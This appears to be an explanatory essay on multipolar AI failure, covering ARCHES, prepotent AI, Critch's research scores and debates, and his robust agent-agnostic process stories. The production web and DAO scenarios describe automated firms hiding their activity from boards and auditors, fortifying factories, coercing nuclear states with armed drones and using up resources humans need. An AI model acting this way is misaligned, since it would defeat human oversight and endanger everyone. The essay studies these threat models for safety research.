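# Multipolar AI failure and robust agent-agnostic processes

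## The terms of the debate and the ideas it began from

Multipolar AI failure is a catastrophe that arises from many AI systems interacting with one another and with the people, companies and states that use them, so that no single system or owner is to blame. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, urged AI researchers to prepare for a world of many systems and many users. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, then told stories of how such a world might end in human extinction. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Other researchers replied that the stories describe the more familiar problem of AI systems not doing what people want. The disagreement matters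 for deciding how much research should go into making one AI system serve one person well, and how much into the arrangements under which many such systems compete.

A *principal* is the person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a customer who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a bank that has a program trade for it. A system is *intent-aligned*, or aligned for short, if it is trying to do what its principal wants. An aligned system can still make mistakes, and it can faithfully serve a principal whose wishes are bad for everyone else. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call it fast if it takes, say, weeks and slow if it takes years, though they draw the line in different places.

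An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Critch and Krueger focused only on extinction, on the grounds that it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it matters.

### One dominant power or several

Before 2020, most writing on AI catastrophe followed one storyline. Programmers build a machine somewhat better than themselves at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, and the cycle repeats so quickly that a single system ends up far ahead of everything else on Earth. If that system is misaligned, it takes control, because almost any goal is easier to reach with all the world's resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. The standard example is a machine that turns the planet into paper clips. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) observed that studies of superintelligence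 (AI well beyond human ability) had typically assumed a mind-like agent pursuing a goal. Not everyone expected a single dominant system. The economist Robin Hanson had long held that a world with many powers was more likely than a world with one, and Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a loss of control spread over many systems.

A *unipolar* future has one dominant power, while a *multipolar* future has several AI-enabled powers that coexist. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats these as the ends of a spectrum, with a single superintelligent system under one global authority at the unipolar extreme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a power in that position a *singleton*. A singleton need not be an AI system, and a world government would also qualify. Bostrom writes in *What is a Singleton?* that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and that they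 may be good, bad or neutral. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, thought a singleton was overwhelmingly likely to be stable once it existed, whereas a multipolar world might or might not be.

The number of powers and the speed of takeoff are separate matters. Critch wrote multipolar stories for both slow and fast takeoffs, though a fast takeoff makes a single winner easier to imagine because a lead of a few weeks could be decisive.

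### Earlier ideas about competition

Bostrom gave multipolar futures one chapter of the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 17* (2015), one of a series of reading-group notes on the book, Katja Grace wrote that the limited space probably did not reflect a consensus that a singleton was likelier or more important. Bostrom assumes in the chapter that cheap substitutes for human labour arrive quickly, regulation is light, and the law protects property strongly. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitute, which may be less than a person needs to live on. All income goes to capital, which includes AI, so people who own capital become very rich and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. Digital minds can also copy themselves far faster than people have children. If every new mind may draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until resources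 run short. Society could avoid this by making parents endow their own offspring. In the long run, competition for wages may even favour minds without conscious experience, and Bostrom considers the possibility of an advanced civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

In that world, most biological humans might scrape by on tiny savings or state subsidies. Grace doubted this in *Superintelligence 18* (2015), replying that people would do quite well if they held some capital, kept most of it from theft and trickery, and did not multiply too fast. The risk of failing any of these conditions did not seem large to her. Bostrom assumes strong property rights in his sketch, so it offers little on how people might lose what they own. It also leaves open whether governments would keep regulation light, a question Grace listed for further study.

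The chapter's population problem belongs to a family of problems, the best known of which is the *tragedy of the commons*. Many users share a resource, and each gets the full benefit of using it a little more while the damage is spread across everyone, so together they ruin it. Suppose a hundred fish farms share a lake, each farm's waste costs every farm $10 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month to run. A farmer who installs a filter pays $300 a month and saves $10, but if all hundred install one, each pays $300 and saves $1,000. Every farmer would prefer the clean lake, but none has a reason to install a filter first, or to keep it running once the others have theirs. In a passage that Critch and Krueger quote, Jason Matheny similarly described protection against extinction as something people underfund because no individual sees a benefit from paying for it.

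Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, collected fourteen situations of roughly this type in the essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He took the name Moloch from the devouring god in an Allen Ginsberg poem and used it for a system that everyone in it may hate but nobody can leave. A sweatshop owner would like to pay better wages, but cheaper rivals would then drive the firm out of business. Countries spend heavily on weapons because any country that stops risks invasion, though the spending leaves none of them safer. In each case competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value. The rest must then do the same, and everyone ends up in about the same competitive position as before, but without the thing they gave up.

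Alexander then asked why this had not already destroyed everything worth having, and gave four reasons. Sometimes resources are plentiful and competition slackens. People have physical limits, so even a slave owner must let slaves sleep. Companies and politicians often win by pleasing customers, workers and voters. And people coordinate through laws, guilds, customs and states. Alexander expected technology to weaken all four. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably while it needs them, but it would stop needing them if robots could pick coffee. His solution was a single superintelligence that shares human values and is more powerful than every competitor. He did not estimate how intense competition must become before a value is lost, or how long that would take, and he said little about why some coordinating institutions hold up better than others.

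Two years later, Alexander (2016) applied the idea to companies in *Ascended Economy?*. In his example, a firm that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program, each time because it is more profitable. An algorithm-run fund buys the shares. The firm's batteries once went into family cars but now go into trucks that carry raw materials between similar firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy would show all the signs of growth while serving nobody. The smallest version has only two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could keep expanding by selling to each other, without any human customers.

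Alexander had trouble seeing how such an economy would arise. The first companies must sell to people, the next can sell to companies that sell to people, and so on, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. He also suggested, tentatively, that humans should be at the bottom of every chain of ownership. That left accident or drift as possible causes. If a hundred layers of suppliers separate a mine from any consumer, and each layer deviates slightly from what the layer below it wants, the mine may end up doing something far from what any person asked for. Alexander did not know whether such drift has limits. He also did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

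Drexler challenged the single-agent storyline in a different way, with a model called *Comprehensive AI Services*. It treats advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design, and the development of new services. Drexler argues that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks step by step, including those of AI research. Automated research can then produce further advances in AI without any one system rewriting its own code. A translation service might use superhuman knowledge of the world and still do nothing except translate. The model includes agents as one kind of product among others.

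Drexler also thought competition gave people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to machines. Speed is often critical in tactical actions, but quality matters more in strategy, and a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Senior decision-makers would probably keep their authority. The report lists risks, including help for bad actors and addictive applications. In the preface, Drexler wrote that the work made problems of what AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, and by implication drew attention to what humans might choose to do with them, a question he left mostly to others. The model fits strong and weak centralisation equally, so it does not predict a multipolar world. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler judged that the framework had held up well, but he took language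 models as a sign that general agents were easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely.

The last of these ideas came from political science. In 2019, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses it to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels focus attention on the last step in a long chain of causes. They proposed a further perspective, *structural risk*, meaning risk that comes from how actors are positioned relative to one another. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. For example, European railways before the First World War worked as their builders intended, but on one prominent and still contested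 reading, their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing mobilisation, helping to cause a war that few of them wanted.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described how AI and structure can each affect the other. If better data processing lets one state track another's missile submarines, for example, the second state may feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even when both states are defensive and no AI system takes part in the fighting. Structure can also change how people build AI. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly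 thinking of cutting the project.

The Uber case is also an accident in the everyday sense, and the limits of the structural risk category have remained unclear since. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the category overlaps with accident and misuse, and that defining it by the special importance of structural causes would leave its boundaries vague. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, offered a simpler test in a comment on Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*: people call a failure structural when they cannot point to a particular person or organisation that did wrong. The gravest harm that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe is nuclear war, and they do not trace a path from there to extinction. Critch counted their work among the successes of earlier thinking but remarked that it paid little attention to the feedback that keeps structural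 pressures in place.

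## Critch and Krueger in 2020: why aligning one AI with one person is not enough

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had shown how competition can push people into dangerous decisions about AI, but not how those decisions could lead to human extinction. Critch and Krueger tried to explain this in ARCHES, published in mid-2020. Critch was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who were already somewhat interested in extinction risk. They did not try to show that extinction was likely, or to say which research mattered most.

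### Prepotent AI

Much of ARCHES rests on a property that Critch and Krueger call *prepotence*. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if the people alive at the time could not stop or reverse the change even if they all suddenly agreed to try. People might still be able to steer a prepotent technology, because altering the kind of change it brings does not count as stopping it.

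A prepotent system doesn't have to be superintelligent. It could be enough for the system to out-research the world's best scientists and engineers, to copy itself and use up resources faster than civilisation could respond, or to manipulate nations into handing over control. Critch and Krueger compare a system that copies itself quickly to a virus, which can kill an animal without being cleverer than it, since the virus only has to get past the immune system.

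Critch and Krueger also define "AI system" broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same maker. An economy of machines could therefore be prepotent even if no single machine in it was. They call a prepotent technology misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment. This differs from intent alignment, because a thousand systems that each did what their owners intended could together be misaligned in the ARCHES sense.

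Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent technology, meaning one that changes the Earth unstoppably, will probably be deadly unless its makers work hard to prevent that. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore remove something that people cannot live without. This argument is strongest for a change picked at random, which is not how anyone would choose one. Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough, and they cite work pointing in opposite directions. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that catastrophic accidents are a normal result of complex, tightly connected systems. Other researchers have studied organisations that do hazardous work with very few failures, such as air traffic control and the crews of nuclear-powered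 aircraft carriers.

### Four kinds of delegation

In ARCHES, delegation means people handing a task to AI systems. Critch and Krueger classify it by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems. A person using one AI assistant is *single/single* delegation. A company running a fleet of delivery robots is *single/multi*, because a well-organised institution can count as one human. Several governments jointly overseeing one system is *multi/single*, and self-driving cars from rival manufacturers carrying different passengers on the same road is *multi/multi*.

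Single/single delegation is the simplest case, and most earlier technical work on catastrophic risk concentrated on it. Critch and Krueger doubt that it would last. Suppose a laboratory builds a powerful system that does what the laboratory wants. Outsiders will seek a share of control, and the creators may start to disagree about how to use the system, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the matter. Either development adds principals. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rivals who see what is possible will try to build their own, so the number of systems grows too. Critch and Krueger call this expected growth in principals and systems the *multiplicity thesis*.

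People may not need to prepare for multi/multi delegation in advance, since ordinary politics might be enough to manage it once it arrives. In support of this view, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the engineers who run the internet's technical standards by rough consensus. Against it, they cite the First World War, in which armies used machine guns and mustard gas before commanders had worked out how to fight with them, and the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which came from competing trading programs. They also ask the reader to imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but if polluting industries sped up the most, they could ruin the environment very quickly, and people might use the upheaval to seize power.

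Critch and Krueger make a value judgement that it is wise to work on the problems of multi/multi delegation before society needs the answers, but they do not predict which view will turn out to be right. Their best example of success is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. A slow takeoff might leave that much time, but a fast one would not.

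### Two tiers of risk

ARCHES divides the ways things could go wrong into two tiers. Tier 1 covers the deployment of technology that humans cannot survive. In four of its five types, one team is responsible because it fails to see how powerful its technology is, fails to see that the technology is misaligned, loses control over its release, or releases it on purpose. In the remaining type, 1a, no single team is responsible. For example, one group might run a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another might publish an algorithm that supplies it. If the system picks up the algorithm, it could become prepotent, meaning too powerful for humanity to stop, without either group having built the dangerous technology alone.

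Tier 2 contains social conditions that make Tier 1 events more likely. Type 2a is a race in which developers neglect safety to win, and type 2d is a breakdown in people's ability to discuss extinction risk sensibly. The other two types, economic displacement and enfeeblement, could arise even if every AI system worked as intended.

Type 2b, economic displacement, starts with AI gradually replacing human workers until machines do most of the trading and consuming. Critch and Krueger call this bleak but not yet a threat to survival. It becomes one if automated companies outcompete every human institution. Idealists might set up the first of these companies to make finance or supply chains more efficient and transparent. Others could move into mining, oil and forestry, and sell raw materials to the rest. If the companies could keep an economy growing without people, humans would have nothing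 the companies needed. The machine economy might then be prepotent, and its waste or resource use would endanger people by default. The leading companies could prevent this by providing something like welfare payments and environmental protection, but they would need a reason to do so that did not depend on what humans produce.

This is close to the economy that Alexander described in *Ascended Economy?*, and it partly answers his puzzle about who would start it. But trade is only one source of human influence. People could also own the companies, tax them or send the police, and Critch and Krueger do not explain how people would lose those powers. Critch developed the same idea in 2021 with his production web, a story about automated companies that stop serving people.

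Type 2c is *enfeeblement*. If machines take over most physical and mental work, people may become worse at both, and then mismanage the dangerous technologies that earlier generations left them. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking measures such as attention span, numeracy and working memory so that people would notice a decline. They admit that most research on how the internet and other media affect health is observational rather than experimental, which makes it hard to base policy on.

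Better single/single delegation could worsen several of these conditions. A developer who trusts its system more may release it sooner and intensify a race. Users who rely on a capable assistant may lose skills. A method that works on weak systems, such as switching off a faulty machine, may create false confidence about systems that society cannot do without. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Research on single/single delegation should help researchers understand the multi/multi case, but deploying the results may still do harm if many interacting systems come into use before anyone understands their interactions.

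### The 29 research directions

ARCHES lists twelve of its 29 research directions under single/single delegation, eight under single/multi, five under multi/single and four under multi/multi. Critch and Krueger put each direction under the simplest kind of delegation it could help with, so these counts are weak evidence of what they thought important.

The single/single directions include getting systems to explain their decisions, learn people's preferences, and shut down safely. One single/multi direction is making the messages that machines send each other readable by humans. Critch and Krueger also propose methods that give each of several principals control over part of a shared system, so that none needs to race to build its own. The multi/multi directions include finding out how much computing power and other resources a group would need to build prepotent AI, so that outsiders know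 which groups to inspect.

Some problems appear only when there are many systems. A hospital can cope if one doctor is out sick, but not if all of them are. Similarly, a method that safely shuts down one machine may be unsafe if it shuts down a thousand at once. Critch and Krueger described problems of this sort in controlling many systems for a single owner, but offered no research directions on that topic.

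The last direction on the list deals with economic displacement. In Critch and Krueger's example, a business owner writes a blog to attract clients. Competitors hire specialists to push their own blogs up Google's rankings, so she pays a firm to design her layout, later to choose her headlines, and finally to write every post. She hands over the work voluntarily because each step benefits her business. Critch and Krueger want researchers to look for *human-compatible equilibria*, meaning economic and social roles in which nobody gains much by replacing a person with a machine. They give a trivial example, a game that rewards only players who prove they are human, and ask whether any nontrivial ones exist.

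Critch and Krueger list possible harms for every research direction. For example, research on cooperation between machines could produce machines that cooperate very well with one another but exclude people.

### Alignment is not existential safety

Critch (2020) went further that November in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scoring existing research fields out of ten. He first objected to how people on AI risk forums commonly used "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" as near-synonyms. He defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction or worse. A world full of aligned systems could still be unsafe if their interactions caused harm.

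The table gives Critch's scores for how much new work in each field would help existential safety. The scores depend on a theory of how technical research helps. Critch expected growing public and political pressure on AI companies to meet various standards, which he calls governance demands. Governments seldom require something that looks technically impossible. If a method for meeting a demand is still ten years of research away, companies can plausibly say that nobody can meet it, which is harder to say once the method exists. Researchers can therefore help by anticipating the demands that will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and solving the technical problems early.

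| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want, in a form that can guide a system | 1/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems to interact, by trial and reward | 2/10 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3/10 |
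| Side-effect minimisation | Stopping a system from doing unintended harm during a task | 4/10 |
| Human–robot interaction | Designing how people and machines work together | 6/10 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to turn many people's views into group decisions | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8/10 |
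| Accountability | Holding people and institutions answerable for what AI systems do | 8/10 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective. He also scored each field for how neglected it was and how much a researcher would learn by working in it, giving agent foundations 8/10 for learning. His helpfulness scores account for other people using the results for their own purposes, so they do not simply rise with the number of agents a field studies. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2/10 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He gave interpretability 8/10, although he classed it as single/single, because rival states might agree to treaties more readily if they could understand one another's systems.

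Critch argues for accountability by comparing technology companies with drug companies. A company that wanted to make synthetic viruses needed certification, had to follow standard safety procedures, and had to let outsiders audit it. In 2020 a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in private with no comparable rules. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, replied in a comment on the post that medical regulators already require companies to document every step of development and can keep a product off the market if the records are poor. He argued that governments could require the same of AI companies at once, without waiting for research on accountability or interpretability. If Holtman is right, a lack of political will is holding back this kind of oversight, and technical research would do less to bring it about than Critch's scores imply.

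Critch gave preference learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mostly to sell products and advertising. He also called alignment research as a whole "generally unhelpful to existential safety". He argued that progress in alignment lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about AI. He saw two ways alignment might help directly and disliked both. People could use it as a metaphor for fitting AI's overall effects to human survival, but the metaphor leaves out the interactions that worried him most. Or they could build powerful aligned systems to make the world safer, which he thought came close to taking over the world in the name of safety. He still valued the field for what researchers learn from it. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) makes the broader and milder claim that no technical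 field, including alignment, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it.

Paul Christiano, whose *What failure looks like* had described a gradual loss of control, replied that Critch had overlooked the ordinary argument for alignment. AI systems might become much more capable than people while trying to do things that nobody wants, and this is less likely if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do. Christiano also saw no need for a takeover, since aligned systems could, for example, help people negotiate and draft agreements.

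### The alignment revolution

When Critch explained his 7/10 rating for computational social choice, he gave a five-step account, his fullest, of what could go wrong after alignment succeeds.

1. Once companies can build very powerful AI that does what its user wants, they will be under pressure to sell it. Sales bring in money and information, hoarding looks antisocial, and politicians will prefer that companies share.
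2. Aligned AI therefore spreads widely. Critch calls this the "alignment revolution".
3. The world becomes far more complicated and harder to understand, unless people work very hard to keep it simple. Humanity finds it harder to follow important events and to make the international economy serve human needs.
4. Events move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms have to keep other algorithms in check. People could instead agree to slow down, but Critch did not think existing laws were good enough to manage such an economy.
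5. Existing laws are nevertheless much better than what many computer scientists would put in their place. Research money and influence should therefore go to the parts of computer science that take most care over turning society's values into rules, above all computational social choice.

Critch thought leaving these questions to the AI systems themselves was a terrible idea, because people who had not studied the questions could not check whether the answers were reasonable.

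Christiano questioned the third and fourth steps. If people can no longer follow or influence what is happening, he argued, an aligned system can help them do so, and improving its ability to help is a single/single problem. Companies and governments can also use aligned AI, and systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and elections. Christiano agreed that laws would need to improve, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them.

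Critch answered that making everyone more powerful does not make a society healthier, and may speed it towards disaster. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users. They should be transparent, and other people should be able to see that they are fair and beneficial. Otherwise, people would fight over what the systems were doing and whom they favoured. He thought such systems were necessary to get the risk of existential catastrophe below about 3% or 1%.

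The steps about sales and complexity are plausible for any useful technology, but they lead to extinction only if institutions also fail to keep up. Critch gives little evidence in the post that institutions will fail to do so. Christiano's reply, in turn, depends on the assumption that governments will adopt AI about as quickly as the companies they regulate.

### A million operations

Critch also made a numerical argument about how safe each use of AI would have to be. He listed six kinds of event that he thought would happen at least a million times. They include a person handing a task to an AI system, a company deploying a system somewhere new, two AI systems interacting, and an hour passing in which AI has more control over the Earth than humans do. A million such hours is about 114 years.

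Suppose that each of the million events has the same chance *p* of not leading to extinction, and that the events are independent. The chance that none of them leads to extinction is then *p*^1,000,000. For this to be 55%, *p* must be 0.55^(1/1,000,000), or about 99.99994%. If each event instead had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to extinction, the chance of getting through all of them would be only about 37%.

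Because real events are not independent, the chance that all of them are safe is a product of conditional probabilities: the chance that the first is safe, the chance that the second is safe given that the first was, and so on. The geometric mean of these probabilities must still be about 99.99994%, but copies of one proven system can reach it more easily than a million unrelated systems. In the extreme case, a million copies of one design do the same job in the same conditions, and either all of them are safe or the first one fails. If engineers are 55% sure the design is safe, the first probability is 0.55, every later one is 1, and the product is 55%. With a million unrelated designs, the success of one is little evidence that the next is safe, so each needs strong evidence of its own.

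However, a good record is not enough to prove that a design is safe. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting from past successes, treats every failure rate as equally likely at the outset. After 1,000 safe operations, it gives only a 0.1% chance that the next million will all be safe. Engineers would need to know why the design is safe. Critch also pointed out that conditions may change between the first thousand uses and the millionth.

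The same reasoning applies to harm that builds up, such as pollution. If society can absorb 100 units of damage, a million operations may cause at most 0.0001 units each on average. (Critch's post has 0.00001, apparently a slip.)

The required figure is easier to meet than it looks, because it is the chance that an event does not lead to extinction. A chatbot that gives bad cooking advice can easily meet it. The calculation also gives the same result whether one owner carries out all million operations or a million owners carry out one each. It shows that widespread use requires very high safety, but gives no reason to think that many principals are more dangerous than one.

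### Reliability and release dates

Critch's low opinion of alignment research depends on how companies decide when to release a system. Christiano challenged him on this in the comments while discussing robustness research, which Critch had rated low for the same reason. Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Better research would then lead to an earlier release without making the released system any safer. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, such as reliability and speed. A company could then release a more reliable system even if it ran more slowly, and the public would get a safer product.

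Critch confirmed that this was roughly his assumption. He thought reliability mattered so much in real deployment decisions that one could treat it as the only factor. Research on reliability would therefore mostly move the release date a little earlier.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system's reliability and speed both start at zero and improve by one point a year, and that extra research raises the gain in reliability to one and a half points a year. In Critch's picture, the company releases the system when reliability reaches 5, so the research moves the release from year 5 to year 3⅓ and leaves reliability at release unchanged. In Christiano's, the company waits until reliability and speed add up to 10, so the research moves the release from year 5 to year 4 and raises reliability at release from 5 to 6. Governments have less time before the release in both cases, but in Christiano's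 the system is also safer, so the question is whether the extra safety is worth losing a year.

Neither of them offered data on how companies decide. The Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed fits Christiano's view better, because the engineers would have had less reason to switch off the emergency brake if it had been less prone to false alarms. But this is only one case, and it involved a test car.

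Krueger later described a third possibility, the "ditch of danger", in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. A badly aligned system is not useful, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work while it is still untrustworthy, and its owner is strongly tempted to deploy it. Krueger's example is a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody, a risk the owner shares with everyone else while keeping the profit. On this account, partial progress in alignment can be more dangerous than none, and the remedy could be much better alignment or rules that stop companies from deploying too early.

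Two other commenters used Critch's theory of governance demands to argue against his scores. One, Nisan, suggested that better alignment methods would strengthen the demand that companies not release products that do things literally no one wants. Rohin Shah argued more generally that regulators will usually ask for some loosely defined property, such as fairness. To comply, developers must train a system to show that property, using methods close to preference learning, and then use robustness research to make sure the property holds in new situations. The fields that Critch scored at 1/10 may therefore be needed to meet the demands he cared about.

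Critch would answer that companies will pay for such work anyway. Shah partly agreed. He put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at about 10% without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future, and cited companies' strong incentives as the main reason it was not higher. He was much more optimistic than Critch about how well ordinary governance would cope. Critch assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to causes other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

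## Robust agent-agnostic processes: how catastrophe could come from no single AI

Critch's November 2020 post explained why success at alignment might not be enough, but it contained no concrete story of extinction. Critch supplied several on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The stories take months or years, but Critch asked readers to look for a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, in the background of each one rather than dwell on the speed.

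A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. The walk is *robust* because if one friend gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is *agent-agnostic* because different friends can lead at different times and the group still arrives. Critch wondered whether "resilient" might be a better word than "robust", since such a process recovers from disturbances.

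Critch suspected that for some routes to extinction, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the arrangements under which all the companies operate. Similarly, if you want to keep one friend away from a restaurant, it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk that friend into leaving the group. The comparison is limited because the participants in a world market can't all talk together and change their plans in a minute, as a group of friends can.

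### The production web

The main story in the post is the production web. Its first version, which Critch labels 1a, goes as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly, and can even settle some conflicts.
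2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that automate little start to fall behind, which pushes the rest to automate too.
3. The most automated companies deliver sooner and negotiate more deals. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without any input from outside companies.
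4. One company in this web builds an "engineer assistant", which can also improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies. The workers leave with generous retirement packages.
5. Goods become very cheap. Banks run by humans are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail that would have told them what the companies were doing.
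6. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Lawsuits get nowhere, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
7. People eventually become certain that the companies are pursuing objectives incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are everywhere, they are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can stop them.
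8. The companies no longer need anyone's goodwill. They use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, until humans can no longer survive.

Each company's objective is roughly to maximise production in its industry, but its exact objective is a large, opaque network of numbers that engineers tuned during the early boom to yield productive business practices.

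ARCHES had left open how people would lose their powers to own, tax and police automated companies. The production web suggests an answer for each. Owners lose control because their boards cannot judge what the companies are doing. Governments lose track of the money. By the time anyone wants to use force, the factories are well defended and people need them to survive. This last answer is the least developed, because Version 1a does not explain who builds the defences or why governments permit them while they could still refuse.

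Two years later, Critch retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI (Critch and Russell, 2023). In this version, the average quality of life at first improves in almost every country. Some companies keep their human workers on principle, but they fail because fully automated rivals are cheaper. The software learns its goals by imitating human business leaders, and ends up pursuing a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The ending is less certain than in the original. Humanity has to agree on when and how to physically shut down the web of companies. At best it manages this and suffers decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst there is a war with the companies, or people die before they can organise a defence.

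### Changing who does what

To show that the outcome does not depend on particular agents, Critch told the story again with the jobs rearranged.

In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. The first product is a coding assistant, which replaces programmers and sometimes chief technology officers. Some companies use it to write software that negotiates deals for them. Later, a company in the web builds a "manager assistant" that decides what to make next and instructs the coding software. From there the story continues as before.

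In version 1c, some banks automate to handle the flow of transactions, so the companies stay with them instead of moving to digital currencies. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. But some countries offer looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then either relax their own rules or lose significance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the web keeps running and the story ends the same way.

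Version 1c is more persuasive than 1a in one respect, because the authorities respond sensibly and competition between countries undermines their efforts, whereas in 1a they fail to keep up. However, 1c assumes that strict countries can't restrain lax ones, for example through tariffs or treaties, and Critch does not discuss why those measures would fail.

In Version 1d, everything happens in little more than a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and, to get people to use it, releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by programs instead of managers. These DAOs search the web for profitable deals, arrange them by email and keep a share of the profit. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably. Some run anonymous news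 sites that publish true information about companies, timed to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs do business with almost every major company.

The DAOs also win over the public. One buys controlling stakes in property companies and builds free solar-powered houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive cars, yachts or new houses. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear-armed state to give up its weapons, after armed drones have visited some of the leaders. Three DAOs then cover the Earth with factories that each build five more a day until they run out of materials. If none ran out, one factory could become about 60 million in ten days. The three DAOs divide the planet between them to avoid fighting, and humans lose the resources they need to live.

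Version 1d explains how the defences get built, which 1a did not: the DAOs pay mining and construction companies to help build fortified sites before anyone organises against them. But 1d is a weaker example of a process with nobody to blame, because sending armed drones to heads of state is a deliberate act and a court could identify which DAO did it.

All four versions move from less automation to more, and from human control to extinction. Critch wrote all four endings, so their agreement isn't evidence that the real world would behave the same way. The stories show what it would mean for an outcome to be insensitive to the details. To believe that the real outcome is insensitive, we need a reason why departures from the path would correct themselves.

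### Flash War

The post also applies the idea to war in *Flash War*, where two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other and its allies if it detects an attack. In version 1a, the detection systems retaliate automatically, and one malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In version 1b, people monitor the systems but have public orders to retaliate if an attack is reported. One team follows those orders after a malfunction produces a false report, and everyone dies.

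Machines make the fatal decision in one version and humans make it in the other, but in both, each country relies on a huge threat to deter the other's. More reliable detectors would make the catastrophe less likely, so it is also fair to call it an accident. Critch says the two descriptions are compatible. A faulty sensor starts a war because the countries distrust each other, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call that distrust a structural risk.

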